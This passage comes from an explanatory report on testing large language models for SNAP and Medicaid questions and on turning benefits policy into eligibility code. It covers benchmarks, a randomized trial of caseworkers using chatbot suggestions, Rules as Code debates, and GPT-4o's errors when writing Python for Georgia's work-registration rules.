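Two people rated the answers, and neither was an expert in the states' policies. This matters most for the accuracy scores, because non-experts can easily miss an error that sounds plausible. According to one answer about Medicaid in Pennsylvania, pregnant women may qualify at the time of birth "regardless of their income or residency status." Medicaid eligibility depends on income, so an expert would probably have questioned this, but the answer scored 5 for accuracy. The raters also had few citations in the first experiment, which made it hard to tell where a model had found its information.

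The percentages in the Digital Government Hub report make weak results look better. Each percentage is the score divided by 5, so the lowest possible score, 1, becomes 20%. Georgia's 1.74 for SNAP completeness appears as 34.74%, but it would be about 18% if 1 counted as 0% and 5 as 100%. The report's text also gives California the lowest relevance score for Medicaid, but its tables show Georgia lowest, at 3.42.

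The DBN concluded that supplying policy documents makes answers more accurate. These two experiments give only weak support for that, because they used different prompts and the first did not score accuracy separately. GPT-4o's average completeness score was lower with the manuals than without them (about 2.4 against 2.7 for SNAP), though the different prompts could also explain this. The third experiment, on extracting rules, is a better test because it gave GPT-4o the same task with and without documents.

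### Tests of newer models

Propel, which makes an app for people on SNAP, tests models with questions that have a fixed answer, which avoids subjective ratings. *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives the example of asking whether a person in Texas with no income and $10,000 in the bank is eligible for SNAP. The model must answer yes or no, or refuse to answer. The expected answer is no, because Texas limits assets. Anyone can check the answer, but this format doesn't test whether a model would explain the rule well.

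Guarino found in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 no longer suggested that $10,000 in savings probably makes a person ineligible. They answered that it depends on the state and that most states would allow it. This is progress on a question where a wrong answer could stop people from applying, but it covers only one rule.

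*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is much broader. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, wrote 459 SNAP questions covering every state and two territories. For each question, SNAP experts validated a checklist of about seven points that a reliable answer should cover. A second model plays the client and answers the tested model's follow-up questions, and a third grades the conversation. Its grades matched the experts' grades 80.6% of the time.

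In the first results, which Vals AI published in June 2026, models met an average of 28.2% of the criteria when they had to answer immediately and couldn't search the web. Letting them search raised the average to 32.7%, letting them ask the client questions instead raised it to 52.7%, and letting them do both raised it to 58.4%. Asking questions helps so much because models need facts about the client that they can't find on the web, such as the size of the household in the Alaska question.

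The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, met 68.1% of the criteria with both kinds of help. By October 12, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. Vals AI attributes the remaining errors mainly to missing data on state and local procedures, but the gain since June came from newer models, so better models also help. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question, which is too long for someone waiting for a reply.

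### What caseworkers do with the answers

A chatbot's accuracy matters to clients only if caseworkers use its answers well. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how well 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits did this in a randomized trial. The DBN did not run the trial. Each caseworker answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

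Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. Those whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher, while those whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate scored only 8 points higher. The gains leveled off at high chatbot accuracy because caseworkers didn't always follow correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%.

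A wrong chatbot suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by roughly two-thirds on easy questions, which about 75% of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04. This is a serious problem for any agency that relies on staff to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

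The trial followed from a real chatbot that Nava built for caseworkers, which uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and cites its sources. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. Chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate raised caseworkers' scores by 24 points, so a tool this accurate could help staff on average but still mislead them in some cases. These gains came under favorable conditions, since caseworkers did not have to write prompts and experts had helped choose the suggestions.

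Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* says in its summary that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%. This appears to be a relative increase, because the average gain of 21 points is about 43% of the control group's score. Caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline during the evaluation's 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

Better answers also leave some barriers in place. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites the trial as evidence that accurate chatbots help caseworkers, but the paper studies Missouri's SNAP call centers. Nearly half of denials there were procedural, because applicants could not get through to complete a required interview. A chatbot might shorten some calls, but explaining the rules correctly would not get those applicants an interview.

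Researchers know less about how applicants use these tools. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people about an LLM assistant for SNAP. The assistant could make the program easier to navigate, but users had to work out how far to trust the assistant. Nine of the ten had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about people with less education.

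### Readable manuals and answers with sources

The DBN advises states to publish each policy manual as at least a single PDF with extractable text. Plain text or a web page with the full policy and its effective date is better. The researchers had to download Georgia's manuals section by section. Parts of California's Medicaid plan were scans, with revoked policy sometimes crossed out in pen. Software that extracts the words but misses the pen mark could present a revoked rule as current.

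This is sensible advice, but the experiments didn't test it by giving a model the same manual in two formats, and the scores don't clearly support it. California's SNAP manual was the longest of the six, yet the answers for California were the most complete. The DBN praises Oklahoma for letting anyone download its whole administrative code, but the answers for Oklahoma had the second-lowest completeness score for Medicaid.

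A conversation that Vals AI published gives more direct evidence. The client asked how long SNAP benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Federal rules let states remove benefits either 274 days after issuing them or after 274 days without activity on the account. The model found both options but could not confirm which one Missouri uses, and reported that the state's policy memos were behind a password. Publishing the rule would have solved this problem. The model sensibly told the client to plan for the stricter rule, but its answer met only three of the five criteria.

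The DBN recommends discouraging the public from using chatbots for benefits information when the answers don't cite a source. Agencies have limited control over this, because people can use any chatbot they like. Rutgers researchers found chatbots on only 11 of 56 SNAP websites, and only four of those supported Spanish.

Citing a source also helps only if someone reads the source. The Georgia answer drew on the state's own manual, so a citation would have looked authoritative. To catch the error, an applicant would have had to open the manual and notice that the passage was about a job program. Agencies can catch such errors before launch by testing a chatbot on questions with known answers. *SNAP scenarios*, a set of 500 questions that agencies can request, marks which answers depend on the state. It focuses on California, so other states would need to check the marked answers against their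 own rules.

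## Turning written policy into working eligibility code

An eligibility system has to give the same result whenever the facts are the same, so states run it on code rather than a chatbot, which composes a new answer each time. Someone has to write that code from the policy manuals. The DBN began working on this step in 2022, before it tested any AI.

### The case for official code

The DBN uses the OECD's definition of Rules as Code, which requires the computer-readable version of the rules to be official. Every state already has coded rules in its eligibility system, but these rules are one contractor's or agency's interpretation of the law, and the public sees only the written policy.

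Kennan and Soka (2022), in *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code*, argued that this arrangement duplicates work and hides how systems reach decisions. Each state, county, nonprofit and vendor reads the same federal documents, writes its own version, tests it, and starts again when a rule changes. At mRelief, a nonprofit that screens people for SNAP online and by text message, policy staff searched government websites, newsletters and a Reddit board for changes and passed them to the programmers. According to a 2023 brief on the Digital Government Hub, groups that build such tools told the DBN they had trouble finding some states' manuals and keeping up with irregular updates.

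Kennan and Soka proposed that the federal government publish code for its own rules and let states add their options. Between 2017 and 2020, 18F, a federal technology team, had built a prototype SNAP calculator along these lines and released the code. The Virginia Poverty Law Center put a version on its website, and volunteers later extended it to every state and territory. Other groups can therefore reuse public code to estimate eligibility. But in 2025, the Digital Government Hub report on the DBN's AI experiments found that no US government agency made its code for determining eligibility open source.

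The Digital Government Network's *Rules as Code* page recommends starting with a shared format for writing rules and a code library. A central rules engine could come later. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand started its rules-as-code program in 2018 and France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law, but most rules-as-code work worldwide is still at the pilot stage.

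Publishing code would not simplify the rules. The woman who buys and prepares food with her brother would still count as a household of two for SNAP and a household of one for Medicaid. Kennan and Soka therefore also want the government to align definitions across programs and protect people who would lose benefits because of the change.

### One rule in three forms

The gross income test for CalFresh, California's SNAP program, shows what Rules as Code would involve. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces a 2020 hearing decision that applies the test. The policy text is short ("A household with income in excess of the standard is ineligible."), but the exceptions and dollar limits are in other passages.

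Put together in plain language, the logic is:

1. If the household has an elderly or disabled member, or is categorically eligible, skip this test.
2. Otherwise, find the limit for the household's size. Use the higher limit if the household has what California calls modified categorical eligibility.
3. If gross monthly income is above the limit, the household is ineligible.

The same rule as structured data, for a household of one, could look like this:

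```
{
  "rule": "gross_income_test",
  "source": "MPP 63-409.111",
  "valid_from": "2019-10",
  "valid_to": "2020-09",
  "household_size": 1,
  "standard_limit": 1354,
  "modified_categorical_limit": 2082,
  "exempt": ["elderly_member", "disabled_member",
             "categorically_eligible"]
}
```

The decision concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone. He earned $728.11 a month at Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. This was above both limits, so he lost his benefits.

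A policy specialist can check the numbered list without knowing how to program. Because the dollar amounts are stored in the data, staff can update them when new limits take effect each October without changing the logic.

### What the Policy2Code teams found

In the summer of 2024, the DBN and the Massive Data Institute asked teams to test whether generative AI could help turn written policy into eligibility code. Twelve teams from the US and Canada presented their work that September, and the Digital Government Hub's *Policy2Code Demo Day Recap* describes each project.

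Two data scientists calling themselves the RAGTag SNAPpers gave GPT-4o mini the federal SNAP regulations and had it calculate benefits for 259 applications from Washington, D.C. The model generally interpreted the rules correctly and explained its calculations clearly, but it included utilities in "shelter costs" when the term should have covered only rent, and it sometimes applied deductions in the wrong order. The order matters because SNAP's shelter deduction depends on the income left after other deductions. The recap doesn't report how many of the 259 amounts were right.

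Nava's team concluded that LLMs are poor at applying a strict formula but useful for summarizing and interpreting text. PolicyEngine, which maintains an open-source model of tax and benefit rules, used its code to calculate the benefit and an LLM to explain the result.

The contractor Ad Hoc worked on making generated rules easier to review, since the people who know SNAP best often can't read Python. Its team had an LLM rewrite policy in a small, restricted language designed for policy experts, who could then correct the rules themselves. The language needed more tuning, and the output still had to go through validation software.

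Most teams measured accuracy, but few looked for bias. Across the projects, results improved when the model had the policy documents and a template of the expected output. The DBN's own team tested both in its third experiment.

### Filling in a rules template

The researchers first asked GPT-4o to identify the rules in policy documents without giving it a structure to follow, but small changes in the prompt changed the output. They then wrote a template by hand, with fields such as the income limit for each family size and the citizenship requirements, so that GPT-4o only had to fill in each state's values.

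GPT-4o did this for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, once from its training data alone and once with policy passages retrieved through RAG. This time, it wrote its own search queries. The researchers compared the results with values they had extracted by hand.

Without the documents, GPT-4o got none of the income or asset limits right in any of the three states. It got every work requirement right, and the citizenship rules in Georgia and Pennsylvania, because these rules vary less between states. With the documents, it filled in nearly everything correctly. The Digital Government Hub report lists three exceptions: the certification period in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly allotment in Texas.

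The certification period is how long a household can receive benefits before it has to renew. The researchers' document set didn't include the passage GPT-4o needed to fill in this field for Georgia, but GPT-4o entered a value anyway, and it was wrong. The DBN suggests asking the model for a reference for each rule. A template could also let the model enter "not found" when the documents don't contain the answer, instead of a plausible wrong number.

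This is the DBN's best evidence that supplying documents helps, but the researchers had already done the difficult work of deciding which rules to include. A perfect score means only that GPT-4o filled in the listed fields correctly, not that the template covered every rule. For example, a template with only one gross income limit per household size could be filled in correctly and still cause a system to reject an elderly applicant who is exempt from that limit.

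### Writing the program

In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a working Python program to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work or qualifies for an exemption. They supplied an excerpt from the state manual and checked that it contained every rule the program needed, so missing rules could not explain any errors.

The researchers tried three approaches. The simple prompt gave GPT-4o the policy excerpt and minimal instructions. The detailed prompt added eight steps, such as listing the required inputs, handling missing answers, storing the rules where staff could easily update them, and writing test cases. The step-by-step approach asked for a summary of the policy, then pseudocode (an outline of the program in ordinary language), then Python. The researchers rated the results by hand.

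| Criterion | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Step-by-step prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying variables | Partial | Good | Good |
| Handling input | Poor | Partially good | Poor |
| Correct output | Incorrect | Partially correct | Incorrect |
| Decision making | Poor | Partially good | Poor (mechanical) |
| Logical consistency | Poor | Improved | Partially consistent |
| Rule coverage | Partial | Improved | Partial |
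| Running the code | Runs (unstable) | Runs (improved) | Doesn't run |

One error in the simple version came from a rule about 16- and 17-year-olds who head a household. The rule checked `school_status`, but the program had never asked about school, so it crashed. A test with a 17-year-old would have revealed the problem, but someone who tested only with a 30-year-old applicant might have missed it.

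An error in the step-by-step version was harder to see. Georgia exempts people from registration if they care for an incapacitated person or a child under six. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but left out the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or caring for a young child. The pseudocode then exempted all caretakers, regardless of whom they cared for, and the Python code copied this, so someone caring for a healthy ten-year-old could avoid registration.

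That mistake would not make a program crash. The step-by-step program crashed because it used "head of household" without defining it. A programmer could have fixed the crash and ended up with code that ran but still gave caretakers the wrong answer.

The detailed prompt probably did best because it made GPT-4o list the inputs before writing the logic, and because the model had the full policy excerpt while it wrote the code. In the step-by-step version, each stage worked from the previous stage's output, so when the pseudocode dropped the condition about the child's age, the Python stage could not recover it.

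This doesn't show that working in steps is a bad idea, since giving GPT-4o the original policy again at each stage might have prevented some of the losses. The comparison also favored the detailed prompt, because the researchers wrote its instructions to fix problems they had seen in the simple version. Even then, the resulting program was only partly correct, and it had threshold values written directly into its logic despite the instruction to store rules separately. A programmer would have to find and edit those values whenever the policy changed.

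### Templates, tests and reviewers

The experiment covered one rule in one state. The researchers had general policy knowledge but no test cases written by policy experts, so they judged the code themselves. They often couldn't tell whether errors came from GPT-4o's interpretation of the policy or from its coding.

The DBN recommends that agencies develop shared rules templates and split programs into small modules that staff can check one at a time. It also sees promise in using an LLM to fill in a template and then generating code from the result. This makes sense, but the researchers did not test the whole process. The step-by-step program in the fourth experiment started from a written summary rather than a completed template.

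The case for test suites is stronger. Two test applicants, one caring for a five-year-old and the other for a ten-year-old, would have exposed the caretaker error. The DBN notes that many eligibility systems already have test cases that could be used this way. For example, the state that runs up to 400 scenarios by hand could run them on AI-written code.

The DBN also wants people to review the output at every stage, and says accuracy and equity must come before efficiency. But review alone may not be enough. In the Los Angeles trial, wrong chatbot suggestions misled many caseworkers even on easy questions, and a programmer who doesn't know SNAP could similarly accept tidy code that exempts every caretaker. Careful review also takes time, and the DBN says it is unclear how much effort LLMs would save and that some of the work may shift from programmers to policy analysts.

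### Who decides what an unclear rule means

Critics of Rules as Code object that turning law into software means settling questions the law left open, often out of public view. In the San Diego case, for example, California counts income that a household "reasonably anticipates" it will receive, and the man said his unemployment benefits might end that month. A caseworker can weigh that possibility, but a program needs a definite test, such as counting the benefits until someone enters an end date, and whoever chooses the test affects who gets food assistance.

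Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2023), in *Rules, Computation and Politics*, looked for such choices in the software that calculates French housing benefits. They couldn't get the source code, so they rebuilt the calculation from the law and met the ministry officials who had written it. They identified three types of previously unnoticed "micro-choices". Better legal training wouldn't remove the problem. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites a study in which legally trained people coded Australia's Copyright Act differently from one another unless they first agreed on key terms.

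Supporters reply that closed systems already contain these choices and that open code would expose them. The DBN wants agencies to publish the law, the plain-language logic and the code side by side so anyone can compare them. The French study supports this reply because its researchers had to reconstruct a public benefit calculation before they could examine it. Open code might also have helped outsiders find the household error in 29 states' Medicaid systems before children lost coverage.

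But publishing the code only helps if someone with the necessary skills reads it. Mistakes in official code could also do more harm, since a misreading in a federal version could spread to every state that adopted it. Agencies would need to record how they interpreted each unclear rule and give people a way to challenge those interpretations. This matters even more when an LLM writes the code, because the code may follow one interpretation with no sign that others were possible.

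### AI-written rules since the experiments

Researchers have since used AI to check benefits decisions as well as to write rules. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla had OpenAI's o1 translate CalFresh regulations into formal logic. They used a solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, to check whether the reason given in a notice supported the county's decision. If the reason did not support the decision, the solver identified the regulations involved.

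They tested this on 50 appeal decisions, each as written and again with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected result about 98% of the time. It was less precise at identifying the relevant regulation, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect. Real notices can contain subtler errors than the reversed decisions, which had obvious contradictions, such as approving someone because their income was too high.

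In the study's worked example, o1 wrote the gross income rule so that anyone whose income exceeds the limit for their household size is ineligible, leaving out the exemption for households with an elderly or disabled member. This made no difference to the man in San Diego, but if a county cut off an exempt 70-year-old for having too much gross income, a solver using only that rule would classify the notice as consistent with the law. The reversed cases would not reveal the omission.

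Newer models have also had trouble with exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules in which one exception overrides another. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right on an invented law about spacecraft certification. In the other seven, it rejected someone or something that qualified. A prompt designed to fix this cut those errors to four but caused 20 wrong approvals. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed.

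The authors work for Aethis, a company that sells an alternative in which LLMs write the rules and conventional software applies them. The alternative's perfect score on the main benchmark is weak evidence, since the benchmark measured agreement with the company's own coded rules. The unannounced change in the model's results is a better argument for this design. An agency can keep running the exact code it has tested, whereas a model that decides each case directly may later behave differently.

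Bae's study is closer to the DBN's fourth experiment because it had four LLMs write executable rules for whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date. Bae graded the results against his own coded reading of the law and against what companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual records. Giving models the right legal provisions appeared to help more when Bae graded against his own reading, though this was partly because of how he set up the comparison.

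The same problem could affect tests of benefits code. If one person interprets a rule, writes the answer key and grades the program, a program based on the same misunderstanding will pass. Appeal decisions and federal quality control reviews could be a more independent check, although they contain errors too. Rules Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that turns laws into code, plans to combine automated tests, comparisons with existing calculators and reviews by LLMs.

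The DBN invited others to repeat its experiments as models improved, but no published study appears to have done so with current models. Those models would probably avoid the undefined variables, because coding agents can now run a program and fix it when it crashes. The caretaker error would be harder to catch, because the code would still run without producing an error message.

Agencies' known plans for AI mostly involve tasks other than turning policy into code. In May 2026, Code for America (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic to build Claude-based tools for caseworkers, starting with a pilot. The tools will answer policy questions, review eligibility documents and draft messages to people receiving benefits. The announcement doesn't mention writing eligibility code.
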